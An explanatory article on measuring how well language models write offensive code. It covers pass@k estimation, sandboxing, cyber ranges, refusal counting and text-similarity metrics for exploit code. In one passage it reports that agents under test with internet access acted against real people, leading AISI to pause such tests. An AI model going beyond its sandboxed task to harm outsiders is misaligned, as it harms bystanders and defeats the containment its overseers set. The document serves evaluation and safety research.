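# Measuring how well AI models write offensive code: pass@k scores and isolated malware laboratories

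## What is measured and how a test runs

Language models learn from very large collections of text and write new text in response to requests. Much of the text they learn from is program code, so they can also write programs, including some that could be used in an attack. Offensive code is code that attacks, enters or controls a computer system. Both criminals and authorised testers use it. Companies pay the testers to break into their networks before an attacker does.

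To measure how well a model writes offensive code, researchers ask it for many programs, run each one in a sandbox, and count how many pass a set of checks. A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits untrusted code's access to the host machine and the network. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes every check for a task. Researchers took the checks and the score from existing benchmarks for ordinary programming, and the isolation from laboratories that already studied malware (malicious software).

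### One task from request to score

Listing files is a harmless job for a function, which is a named piece of code that other code can call. The function receives a folder and a file type and returns a list of every file of that type, including those in subfolders. Backup software does this, but an intruder's program also does it when searching a machine it has just reached. For that reason, *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) included a file-listing task in its tests of very small models. Its procedure illustrates the usual steps.

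A test begins with a task description in ordinary language. The description must specify the function's name and inputs, because the test code will call the function by that name. Software called a harness then sends the description to the model, gives it tools and limits, and records the result. Hortea and colleagues' harness collected ten programs, called samples, for each description. The researchers repeated the whole experiment ten times from fixed random starting points, which makes 100 programs for each set-up, and reported the average and the spread.

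A model's reply often mixes code with explanation, so the harness extracts the code and starts with quick checks. It checks that the code follows the grammar of the programming language, has a function with the expected name and inputs, and contains the elements the task needs, such as a command that reads a folder. The harness deletes all comments before that last check, since a comment can contain a command that the program never uses. If a sample fails any of these checks, the harness does not test it further.

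The rest have to run, so the harness adds unit tests, short pieces of code that call the function and compare its answer with a known one, and starts the combined program in a separate process. For the file-listing function, a test might create a folder with two text files, a picture and a subfolder that holds a third text file, then check that the function returns exactly three names when asked for the text files. Hortea and colleagues typically allowed 15 seconds, after which the harness stopped the program and recorded a failure, along with any error messages.

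Together these checks make up the test oracle, which determines whether a sample passes. Samples get no partial credit, so a function that finds only two of the three text files fails. The harness records whether each failed sample stopped at the grammar, at the task's requirements or during the run. It records only the first fault, so a program with several faults appears under one heading. The pass@k formula then uses the number of passes among the ten samples to estimate the chance of success within, for example, one, three or five attempts.

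### Why one request gives many programs

A model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model at temperature zero always takes the most probable token, while a higher temperature flattens the probabilities so that less likely tokens are drawn more often. One early draw can change everything after it. When asked for the file-listing function, a model may call a routine from the language's library in one sample, write its own loop through the subfolders in the next, and leave out the subfolders in a third. Hortea and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2, which is low enough to keep the layout of the code intact but still allows some variety.

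Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical programs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes most of the remaining variation to changes in server load. A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different totals. When two tokens are almost equally probable, that small difference can change which one the model picks.

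A single sample is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows three example problems on which one sample from the model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing. A tester who drew one sample for the middle problem would record a failure about five times in six, and might conclude that the model could not solve it. On the hardest problem, even ten samples would all fail about 95 times in 100 (both figures are calculated from the published chances). Ten samples are enough to distinguish problems the model usually solves from those it occasionally solves, but too few to distinguish problems it rarely solves from those it never solves.

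The samples also have to be separate attempts. Jiang and colleagues found evaluation software that used the number of unit tests as the number of attempts, although ten tests of one program still cover only one attempt. Keeping attempts separate takes more work when testing an agent, a model that works on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. Each sample is then one complete attempt, which may involve dozens of commands and leaves changed files and settings behind. Unless the harness resets the environment, the next attempt starts with those changes in place.

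### Four questions behind one number

Suppose a model gives ten replies to the file-listing request (the figures are invented). Two are refusals, one is a program that can't start because of a syntax error, three are programs that run but miss the files in subfolders, and four are programs that pass every test. The pass rate is 40%, although 80% of the replies attempted the task and 70% contained a program that ran. A reader can't work out those other two rates from the pass rate alone, and none of the three is a good measure of harm.

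The first measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answer works. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen public collections of malicious-code requests. They distinguished tests of refusal from tests of programming skill and from tests of whether code written for an innocent purpose contains accidental security holes. Writers on "code security" often fail to separate these. Young and Moody also consider refusal rates from different collections not comparable. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 requests, and some mix requests for an explanation of malware with requests for the program itself.

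Some replies also fall between answering and refusing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examines student teams who asked models for help while defending computers in a competition. It sorts the unhelpful replies into flat refusals, refusals with an explanation or a deflection, and generic guidance that leaves out the usable detail. A simple count of refusals would probably miss the last group, since a vague answer can look like compliance.

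Code can run without doing its job. For example, a file-listing function that always returns an empty list runs without error. To catch this, a tester needs to check functional correctness, which means judging a program by what it does when run rather than by how its text looks. That check covers only the cases in the test oracle. If the test folder has no file with its extension in capital letters, a function that overlooks such files will pass.

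Unit tests do not measure harm outside the laboratory. The same correct function can be part of a backup program or an intruder's toolkit, and the harm depends on who runs it, on whose machine, with what access, and whether anyone notices in time. It also depends on uplift, the term researchers use for how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the means already available. For file listing, the uplift is close to zero whatever the pass rate, because programming manuals already contain working examples.

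### What makes offensive code awkward to test

The harness can check the file-listing function by comparing the list it returns with the correct one. But an attack's success is often a change to another machine, such as an account gaining more rights or a server accepting commands from an unauthorized user. The tester must build that machine, put it into a known state and find a sign of success that software can read.

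One common sign of success is a flag, a secret string of characters. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested agents on Cybench, a set of 39 security puzzles, each with a flag that an agent should reach only by solving the puzzle. The harness allows three submissions and compares each with the correct string, so it can score a complicated event on another machine by comparing text.

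Larger tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which researchers can try a multi-step attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called Zero Energy that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an agent starts from one machine on the network and succeeds if it gains administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. The goal is clear, but reaching it does not prove that the agent took the route the designers intended. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models an easier start than AISI had planned. Ranges are also slow to make. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

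The code may also damage the machine that tests it. Even badly written code with no harmful purpose can loop forever or use up the memory. Chen and colleagues set ordinary programming exercises, but still built a sandbox to stop generated programs from altering the host, persisting on it, reading sensitive material or sending data out. Offensive coding tasks may require these very effects. Testers therefore need containment, which means everything that keeps the code and its effects inside the laboratory. The layers of containment range from a separate process to a separate network.

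Tighter containment can make a test less realistic. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests until it tightened its controls.

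A model that refuses to write a program fails every check because there is nothing to test. Kassianik and colleagues counted refused runs as failures in the score but also reported them separately. Their harness flagged a run as a refusal when the model replied with a stock phrase of apology, inability or policy and used no tool, or when the provider's filter blocked the reply. The separate count was essential for interpreting the result of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. It scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 runs before using any tool, and Kassianik and colleagues rightly do not treat that zero as evidence that it lacks ability.

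*PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), follows the opposite rule. The tester reruns a refused request and leaves the refusal out of the capability score. For the ten invented replies above, the first rule gives four passes in ten. Dropping the two refusals would give four in eight, and rerunning them could give four to six in ten. A pass rate that includes refusals is closer to what a customer would get from the product, while one that leaves them out is closer to what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Either rule is reasonable, but a single figure is hard to interpret without a refusal count.

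It is cleaner to measure task completion and refusal separately from the start. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, used one automated judge to decide whether an agent had completed a task and another to decide whether it had refused. AISI avoids most refusals by testing models with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not describe the public versions of the models, which have safeguards on.

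### Who runs the tests, and for what

University groups do much of the published work. Hortea and colleagues, at universities in Naples and Madrid, wanted to warn defenders early about malware that carries its own small language model. They chose only models whose files anyone can download, partly because a company can change a model on its own servers without notice, which would make the experiment impossible to repeat.

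Developers test their own models, as Chen and colleagues did at OpenAI with 164 hand-written programming problems. Developers now also use cyber tests in their risk frameworks, which set out the precautions that a given level of ability requires, so the results affect how a company releases a model and to whom. Jones and colleagues observe that these frameworks, like most academic benchmarks, focus more on whether a model can do a task than on when it should refuse. Companies that want a model for their own security staff need to know how much a solved task costs, so Kassianik and colleagues compared models at fixed budgets.

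The UK's AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is prominent among government bodies, and developers give it access to some models before launch. Its results are quickly used in public advice. After two OpenAI models took over the Zero Energy network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their risks and deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as cautioning that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could escape the notice of a capable security team.

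## Pass@k and the switch to running the code, 2019 to 2021

Researchers first graded program-writing models by measuring how closely their output resembled a reference, a program written by a person. The strictest measure was exact match, which accepts only identical text. BLEU, a looser score borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words the two texts share. Neither measure requires running the program, so both take little compute and pose no risk to the machine.

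### Why overlap scores fail for code

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) gave a simple example of the problem. Its system translated pseudocode, a line-by-line description in plain English, into the programming language C++. If b is either true or false, the lines "if (b)" and "if (b == true)" do the same thing, but exact match marks one of them wrong. Longer programs leave far more room for such differences. Kulal and colleagues collected 18,356 accepted solutions to 677 programming-contest problems, about 27 per problem, and solutions to the same problem mostly do the same job with different code.

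Overlap scores also reward programs that don't work. One exercise that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 is to add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. A program that uses the odd positions instead can differ from the reference by a single digit, so it would get a high overlap score while giving wrong answers. Chen and colleagues tested for this effect on four randomly chosen exercises by comparing the BLEU scores of passing and failing programs from Codex, an OpenAI model with extra training on Python code. The two groups' scores overlapped heavily, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones.

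Kulal and colleagues therefore ran the programs. Each program came with an average of 38.6 test cases, each pairing an input with the correct output. The system could use the public test cases while it searched for a solution. The rest stayed hidden until the end, to catch programs that passed only the public ones. The system's first choice for a line was correct 84 to 87% of the time, but it got every line right in only 18.2% of the programs in one test set and 32.0% in the other.

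The system produced up to 100 candidate translations for each line and combined them into whole programs. It compiled and tested these programs in turn, starting with the most probable, until one passed the public tests or it ran out of trials. Kulal and colleagues called their score "success rate at B", the share of test programs for which the system found an accepted solution within B trials. The first choice alone succeeded about a quarter of the time, and 100 trials raised the rate to 44.7%. *Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) used the same dataset and nearly the same measure.

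Chen and colleagues credited this work with the pass@k measure but changed what counted as an attempt. In *SPoC*, each trial was the next entry in a ranked search, so the outcome of one trial affected what the system tried next. Codex wrote each program from scratch in response to the same request, so its attempts were independent random draws, as the mathematics of pass@k requires.

Chen and colleagues also needed exercises that were not in Codex's training data. That data came from the public code-sharing site GitHub, where more than ten collections held solutions to problems from the contest site that Kulal and colleagues had used. They therefore wrote 164 Python exercises by hand and called the set HumanEval. Each exercise gives a function's name, its inputs and a short description, and has 7.7 unit tests on average. Chen and colleagues defended using tests to judge code by pointing out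 that most programming teams accept new code only after it passes tests.

### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Suppose that every program a model writes for a task has the same chance p of passing. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one pass is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark's score is the average of this quantity over its tasks.

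The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from samples. The most direct way is to draw k programs for each task and count the tasks with at least one pass. But this gives only a yes or no for each task, and a second run may reverse it. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 programs per task, for values of k up to 100, and used all of them in the estimate.

Let n be the number of samples and c the number that pass. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. Since n − c samples failed, C(n − c, k) of those selections contain only failures. The share of selections with at least one pass is the estimate of pass@k:

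1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If two of ten samples pass and k is 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples, 56 of which draw only from the eight failures. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Drawing the samples one at a time gives the same answer, because the chance that all five are failures is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6, or 0.222. Software uses a similar product because the counts become enormous (C(200, 100) has 59 digits). If fewer than k samples failed, every selection contains a pass and the estimate is 1.

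The estimator is unbiased, meaning that the estimate from a single run can be too high or too low, but the average over many runs equals the true pass@k. This is because any k samples are k independent attempts, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The estimator averages over all possible selections of k samples, and averaging quantities with the same expected value leaves that value unchanged.

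Chen and colleagues proved it with algebra. The number of passes c follows the binomial distribution, so the expected share of all-failure selections is the sum, over every possible c, of

[C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)] × C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n − c)

The three counting terms reduce to C(n − k, c). Factoring (1 − p)^k out of the sum leaves the probabilities of every possible number of passes in n − k attempts. These add up to 1, so the whole expression equals (1 − p)^k.

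With two passes in ten samples, putting the observed pass rate of 0.2 into the first formula in place of p gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672, well below 0.778. This is equivalent to putting each sample back before drawing the next, so the same failed program can count several times.

A task with p of exactly 0.2 has a pass@5 of 0.672. The shortcut gives that value when ten samples contain two passes, but some runs will have none and others four. Averaged over all possible runs, the shortcut gives 0.594 and the unbiased estimator gives 0.672 (both calculated from the binomial distribution). The shortcut's score falls further on unlucky runs than it rises on lucky ones, because the curve of pass@k against p rises steeply at first and then flattens. Chen and colleagues found that some of the gap remained even when n was more than five times k. Since the gap shrinks as n grows, a laboratory that used the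 shortcut could raise its model's score just by drawing more samples.

### What a large k does to the score

A model that rarely solves an exercise will probably solve it at least once if it has enough tries. The hardest of Chen and colleagues' three example exercises had a 0.5% chance of success per try. The chance of at least one success rises to 39% in 100 tries and 99% in 1,000 (calculated from the formula).

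Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 exercises with one sample and 70.2% with 100. GPT-3, a general language model from the same company, solved none with one sample. A table in the same paper instead gives Codex 72.3% with 100 samples, and Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) used that figure in *CodeGen* to compare their own models with Codex.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 300 million parameters | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
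| Codex, 12 billion parameters | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |
| CodeGen-Mono, 16.1 billion parameters | 29.3% | 49.9% | 75.0% |
| code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model | 47.0% | 74.9% | 92.1% |

(Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

The two Codex models show how much the choice of k affects a comparison. The larger model solved 28.8% of the HumanEval exercises with one sample per exercise. A model 40 times smaller solved 36% with 100 samples. Readers need to know k to interpret a score of 36%, because it could come from a strong model given one attempt or a weaker model given many.

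Temperature also affects the score. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 gave the best pass@100. A low temperature keeps the model to its most probable choices, which is best when a tester draws only one program. When the tester draws 100, more variety helps, because near-copies of a wrong program would all fail.

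Nijkamp and colleagues ran each of their models at three temperatures and reported the best result for each k, a procedure they attribute to Chen and colleagues. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures, and a user who fixes one temperature may not get both. Choosing the best of three results also slightly favours lucky ones.

Scores on HumanEval rose quickly after 2021. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023), a survey, reports scores of 67% on the first attempt for GPT-4 and more than 90% for the best system on a public leaderboard. Some newer studies of ordinary coding report only pass@1. *SpecCoder* (2026) does so because developers typically rely on the first program a model generates.

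### What the average over tasks hides

Codex solved 46.8% of the 164 exercises when given ten samples for each. If every exercise had been equally hard, with a 28.8% chance of success per sample, it would have solved about 97% (calculated). The actual figure was lower because Codex nearly always solved some exercises and almost never solved others.

Two hypothetical benchmarks with two tasks each show how much this matters. On the first, a model has a 50% chance of solving each task per attempt. On the second, it always solves one task and never solves the other. Pass@1 is 50% on both. Pass@5 rises to 97% on the first but stays at 50% on the second, where more attempts help with neither task. The difference matters a lot to a security team, because a model that fails at first will nearly always succeed within a few more attempts in the first case, but never in the second.

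A different measure, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts at a task pass. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), which tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. An agent that handles a refund correctly only once in five tries is no use to an airline. For one task, pass^k is p^k, and the unbiased estimate from n samples with c passes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of k-sample selections that contain only passes. It equals pass@1 when k = 1, but pass^k and pass@k can differ for larger k. On the benchmark with two tasks that each pass 50% of the time, pass^5 is about 3%, while on the one with a task that always passes and a task that always fails, it is 50%.

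This difference can appear with only three attempts. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks with several stages. On a group of 48 tasks, one agent, GLM-5.3-Flash, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54.2%, but succeeded all three times on only 31.2%. These percentages correspond to 26 and 15 tasks, so the agent had both successes and failures on 11 tasks (calculated from the percentages).

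Putting the observed pass rate into p^k makes a model look more reliable than it is on pass^k, whereas the same shortcut makes it look worse than it is on pass@k. With eight passes in ten samples and k = 5, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is 0.222, while 0.8^5 is 0.328. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks with 20 trials per task, sets out both formulas. It helps to check which formula a study used, particularly when the number of samples is small.

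### What has to be true for the score to mean anything

Samples for pass@k must be independent and have the same chance of passing each time. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts, for example by reading error messages and repairing its code. Such a model may do much better than independent draws would suggest. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the estimators for pass@k and pass^k hold for agents when earlier attempts change nothing for later ones.

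The chance p depends on the whole test set-up as well as the model. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, point out that changing the prompt, time limit or method of extracting the code changes the quantity being measured. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, asked five OpenAI models to solve the HumanEval exercises under 27 combinations of output format, assigned role and urgent wording. For GPT-4o-mini, one combination lowered the pass rate by 12.2 percentage points more than the separate effects of its three parts would predict. Some failures came from the harness. When models put code inside JSON, a structured text format, they sometimes encoded line breaks in an unusual way, and pass rates fell almost to zero unless the harness corrected for it.

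The tests must reliably distinguish correct code from wrong code, and HumanEval's were too weak. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which generates extra test inputs by using a language model and by making small changes to existing inputs. The enlarged benchmark, HumanEval+, caught a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. Jadhav and colleagues, who still used HumanEval+ in 2026, reported about 764 tests per exercise. Running that many tests takes time, so EvalPlus also has a version 47 times smaller that catches a similar share of faults.

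Weak tests distort pass@k more as k grows. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but 1% of its programs pass the tests by accident. Its pass@1 on that task is 1% when it should be 0. With 100 attempts, there is a 63% chance (calculated) that at least one program passes and the task counts as solved. A high pass@100 from weak tests is therefore much weaker evidence of ability than a high pass@1 from the same tests.

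Tests can also reject correct programs. When Chen and colleagues collected extra training exercises, they found that some descriptions left out details that the tests required, so a reasonable solution could fail. They had Codex write 100 programs for each exercise and dropped the exercise if none of them passed its tests. This removed many unfair exercises, and no doubt some that were fair but too hard for Codex.

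Finally, someone or something has to be able to pick out the program that works. With 100 samples, pass@k counts a task as solved even if only one program passes. Chen and colleagues described the score as the result of letting a judge who has seen the tests choose the best of k samples. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample and 77.5% with the best of 100. Choosing the program to which the model had given the highest average probability per token, without using the tests, raised the score only to 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 samples depended on knowing which program worked.

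Even a few visible tests can help identify correct programs. On the easiest group of problems in APPS, a larger set of programming exercises, Codex solved 4.1% with one sample. Chen and colleagues then drew 1,000 programs per problem, kept those that passed the three example tests printed in the problem statement, and picked one of these. The success rate rose to 22.8%. Pass@k doesn't measure whether an attacker has any comparable test for offensive code under real-world conditions.

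### How precise a score is

In the invented file-listing test with four passes in ten samples, the pass rate was 40%. Ten samples cannot fix the true rate closely. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values, from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated experiments. *MARC* (2026), a study of models that write code for 3D objects with moving parts, uses a version called the Wilson interval. If q is the observed pass rate, n the number of independent results and z is 1.96, its two ends are

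[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

If 4 of 10 programs pass, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 17% to 69% (calculated). If a tester draws one program for each of HumanEval's 164 exercises and 47 pass, the interval runs from 22% to 36%, so two models whose scores differ by five points may well be equally good.

A benchmark score is uncertain because another run would produce different programs and another set of tasks would be harder or easier. Published intervals often cover only one of these. *SpecCoder* draws one program per task and resamples the tasks to build its interval. *COBALT* (2026), which tests a method for training code models, keeps the tasks fixed and resamples the 16 attempts at each. It reports a gain of 9.0 points on one benchmark, with an interval from 8.0 to 10.2. That interval is narrow partly because it excludes the choice of tasks.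 It also excludes how much the result would change if the researchers trained the model again.

More samples per task make pass@k steadier. If n equals k, the formula has nothing to average, so each task scores either 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times as many samples as k. Chen and colleagues took 200 samples for a k of 100, which is at the low end of that range. For a benchmark of 974 tasks, the paper puts the worst-case margin from sampling at 1.4 or 2.0 percentage points, depending on the settings. The margin grows as the number of tasks falls, so a benchmark with 20 tasks needs more samples per task to reach the same precision.

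In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of p. The method starts with a probability for each possible value of p and updates those probabilities with each result. If every value of p is equally likely at the start, the estimate after c passes in n samples is (c + 1)/(n + 2). Four passes in ten give 0.417, and no passes in ten give 0.083 instead of zero. The method also gives a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability. The paper advises against ranking one model above another when their intervals overlap.

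They tested the method on eleven models that answered each question from four mathematics competitions 80 times. The final order was defined as the ranking by average accuracy after all 80 trials. On one competition, the Bayesian ranking settled into that order after about 27 trials on average, while the pass@k rankings needed about 49. On two others, the pass@k rankings often did not settle at all. The comparison favors the Bayesian method, which always ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. Pass@k measures something else, and a model that occasionally solves a wide range of tasks can deserve a higher pass@k rank. The case for reporting intervals is strong, but the experiment doesn't show that pass@k is the wrong measure for someone who can try many times.

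### What zero passes can prove

Offensive coding tasks often end with no passes at all, and a pass rate of 0% is easy to misread. The simplest textbook interval makes this worse, because it shrinks to zero width and seems to show that success is impossible. A better method is to find the largest p that would still make the result believable. If p is the chance per try, 100 failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^100. This falls to 5% when p is 2.95%, so 0 of 100 still allows a success rate of about 3% per try. For larger samples, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. (The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, the type that Singh and Singh use, is more cautious and gives 3.6%.)

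At a success rate of 3%, someone who makes another 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After ten failures and no successes, the upper bound is 26% per attempt. A tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row to lower it to 0.1%.

Pooling failures from different tasks doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs the model to succeed on only one task. If a model fails ten times on each of ten tasks, the 100 failures limit its average success rate to about 3%, but its success rate on any one of those tasks could still be up to 26%.

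### Estimating pass@k beyond the number of samples

The unbiased estimator works only when k is no larger than n. Companies and regulators may want to know what happens in 1,000 attempts or more, because popular models receive a huge number of requests. Generating thousands of programs for every task takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to extrapolate the curve from a smaller test.

A common way to forecast pass@k at larger k is to plot it against k on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues found several faults in this method. The points on the line come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The true curve may not be straight, or may become straight only at values of k that the test never reached. They instead assume that the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family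 of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the observed passes and failures. They take most of their samples from the tasks that look hardest. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of the older methods when checked against 10,000 actual samples per task.

Singh and Singh agree that such forecasts can be useful, but show that the data cannot confirm the assumption behind them. If the two invented benchmarks with the same pass@1 each had a million tasks, with one sample per task, half the samples would pass on both. The results would not show whether the model has an even chance on every task or always solves half of them. Adding more tasks would not help, because only a second sample from the same task can distinguish the two cases. Singh and Singh prove more generally that with n samples per task, the pattern of passes determines pass@k up to k = n. Beyond that, different spreads of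 difficulty usually fit the results equally well but give different values of pass@k.

To measure the uncertainty, they took a public collection of 10,000 answers per problem and calculated what a tester with only 16 answers per problem could have concluded about the share of problems left unsolved after 1,000 attempts. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, that share could have been anything from 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600, while the full data gave 3.1%. The range for programming-contest problems was much narrower in relative terms, from 50% to 78%. With 64 answers per problem, the range for the mathematics set shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so a real test with about 100 problems would leave more uncertainty.

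Singh and Singh also compared the beta-distribution forecast with estimates from the full data for four pairings of a model with a problem set. In three, the forecast overestimated the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts by 6 to 43%. In the fourth, on school mathematics problems, it underestimated that share by a factor of at least 85. The model had solved 126 of the 127 problems in more than 20% of its attempts at each, and the remaining one in 13 of 10,000 attempts. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems probably gave too little weight to the hard one. In tests of offensive code, a rare success on a hard task may be the most important result, and such a forecast is likely to get it wrong. Singh and Singh recommend at least k samples per task for any directly reported pass@k, and separate labels for forecasts beyond that number. By that rule, a study with ten programs per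 task can report pass@10, but any pass@1,000 figure it gives depends on an assumption about how difficulty varies between tasks.

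## Scoring offensive code, from text comparison to execution, 2021 to 2025

Researchers who trained models to write offensive code kept scoring it by comparing text for several years after Chen and colleagues published pass@k. In *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Liguori, Improta and colleagues (2022) describe both pass@k and the earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. They adopted neither method because someone has to write the unit tests by hand, which they considered often unfeasible for large amounts of generated code.

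The researchers used two collections that pair English descriptions with code from published exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security hole. One had 3,715 pairs in assembly, a language that corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions, and the other had 15,540 in Python. They set aside a tenth of each for testing, or about 1,900 pairs in all. At HumanEval's average of 7.7 tests per exercise, someone would have had to write nearly 15,000 tests (calculated).

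Many of the pieces were also hard to test on their own because, unlike HumanEval's functions, they return no answer. The average piece of assembly had fewer than five tokens, and many were a single instruction, such as adding one number to another. Such a piece changes a value in memory or in a register, one of the processor's small storage slots, and it may refer to a part of the program outside the request.

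Liguori and colleagues wanted to help authorised testers write proof-of-concept attacks, which show a software maker how serious a flaw is. They trained their own models instead of using public services such as ChatGPT, because those services restrict malicious uses and because attackers and defenders both want to hide their techniques from each other.

### Twenty-three metrics and a human reference

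To find out how well text scores can replace human judgement, Liguori and colleagues tested Seq2Seq, an older type of translation network, and CodeBERT, a model already trained on millions of lines of ordinary code. Several of the researchers independently read every piece of generated code and marked it 1 if it did what the description asked and 0 if it did not, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They judged 53% of the assembly and 59% of the Python correct.

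They also calculated 23 automatic scores for the same output. Fifteen were versions of ROUGE and four were versions of BLEU, both of which count shared words or runs of words. The other four were exact match, edit distance, compilation accuracy and METEOR, a word-alignment score. Edit distance is based on how many single-character changes turn one text into the other, and here a higher score means a closer match. Compilation accuracy is the share of code pieces that follow the language's grammar. The 23 scores ranged from 17% to 87% on the assembly and from 5% to 91% on the Python, so a researcher could have reported almost any level of success by choosing a different metric.

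A metric can match the average human score and still misjudge individual pieces of code. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, gave the assembly an average of 0.53, the same as the human average. But correct pieces averaged only 0.74 and wrong ones 0.28, and the two errors cancelled out. The Pearson correlation is a stricter test because it compares the automatic and human scores piece by piece. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

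| Metric | Assembly, Seq2Seq | Assembly, CodeBERT | Python, Seq2Seq | Python, CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Edit distance | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Compilation accuracy | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Exact match tracked human judgement best on assembly, and edit distance tracked it best on Python. ROUGE-4 and BLEU-4, which compare runs of up to four words, did worst on both, mainly because the pieces of code are short. A three-word instruction contains no run of four, so ROUGE-4 scored an addition instruction zero even though it was identical to the reference.

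The metrics also differ in how often they accept code that doesn't do its job (a false pass) or reject code that does (a false failure). Exact match, which accepts only code identical to the reference, produced no false passes in this study, but it rejected 21% of the correct assembly and 57% of the correct Python. Python offers more ways to write the same thing, so correct code is less likely to match the reference.

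Edit distance can give wrong code a high score and correct code a low one. In one of the paper's examples, code meant to check that a count is odd differs from the correct version by one character and makes the opposite check, yet it scores 0.94 out of 1. In another, a correct comparison of two strings scores only 0.47 because it is worded differently. No single cut-off for correct code would classify both examples correctly. The recommendation to use edit distance for offensive Python is therefore weak. Its correlation of 0.57 with the human scores accounts for only about a third of their variation (calculated), and the correlations for METEOR and exact match were almost as high on CodeBERT's output.

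Compilation accuracy has the opposite weakness to exact match. Every correct piece compiled, but so did 72% of the wrong assembly and 79% of the wrong Python. Some later work on malware still reports compile counts. *MalGEN*, a paper on malware generation, lists in its related-work table a 2024 study in which only 211 of 400 generated samples compiled. If this second-hand figure is right, at most 53% of the samples could work without repairs, and the true share may be much lower.

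### Checking whether two pieces of code do the same thing

Four of the same researchers helped develop ACCA (Assembly Code Correctness Assessment), a method that compares behaviour. *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which needs no unit tests but does need a correct reference program for each description.

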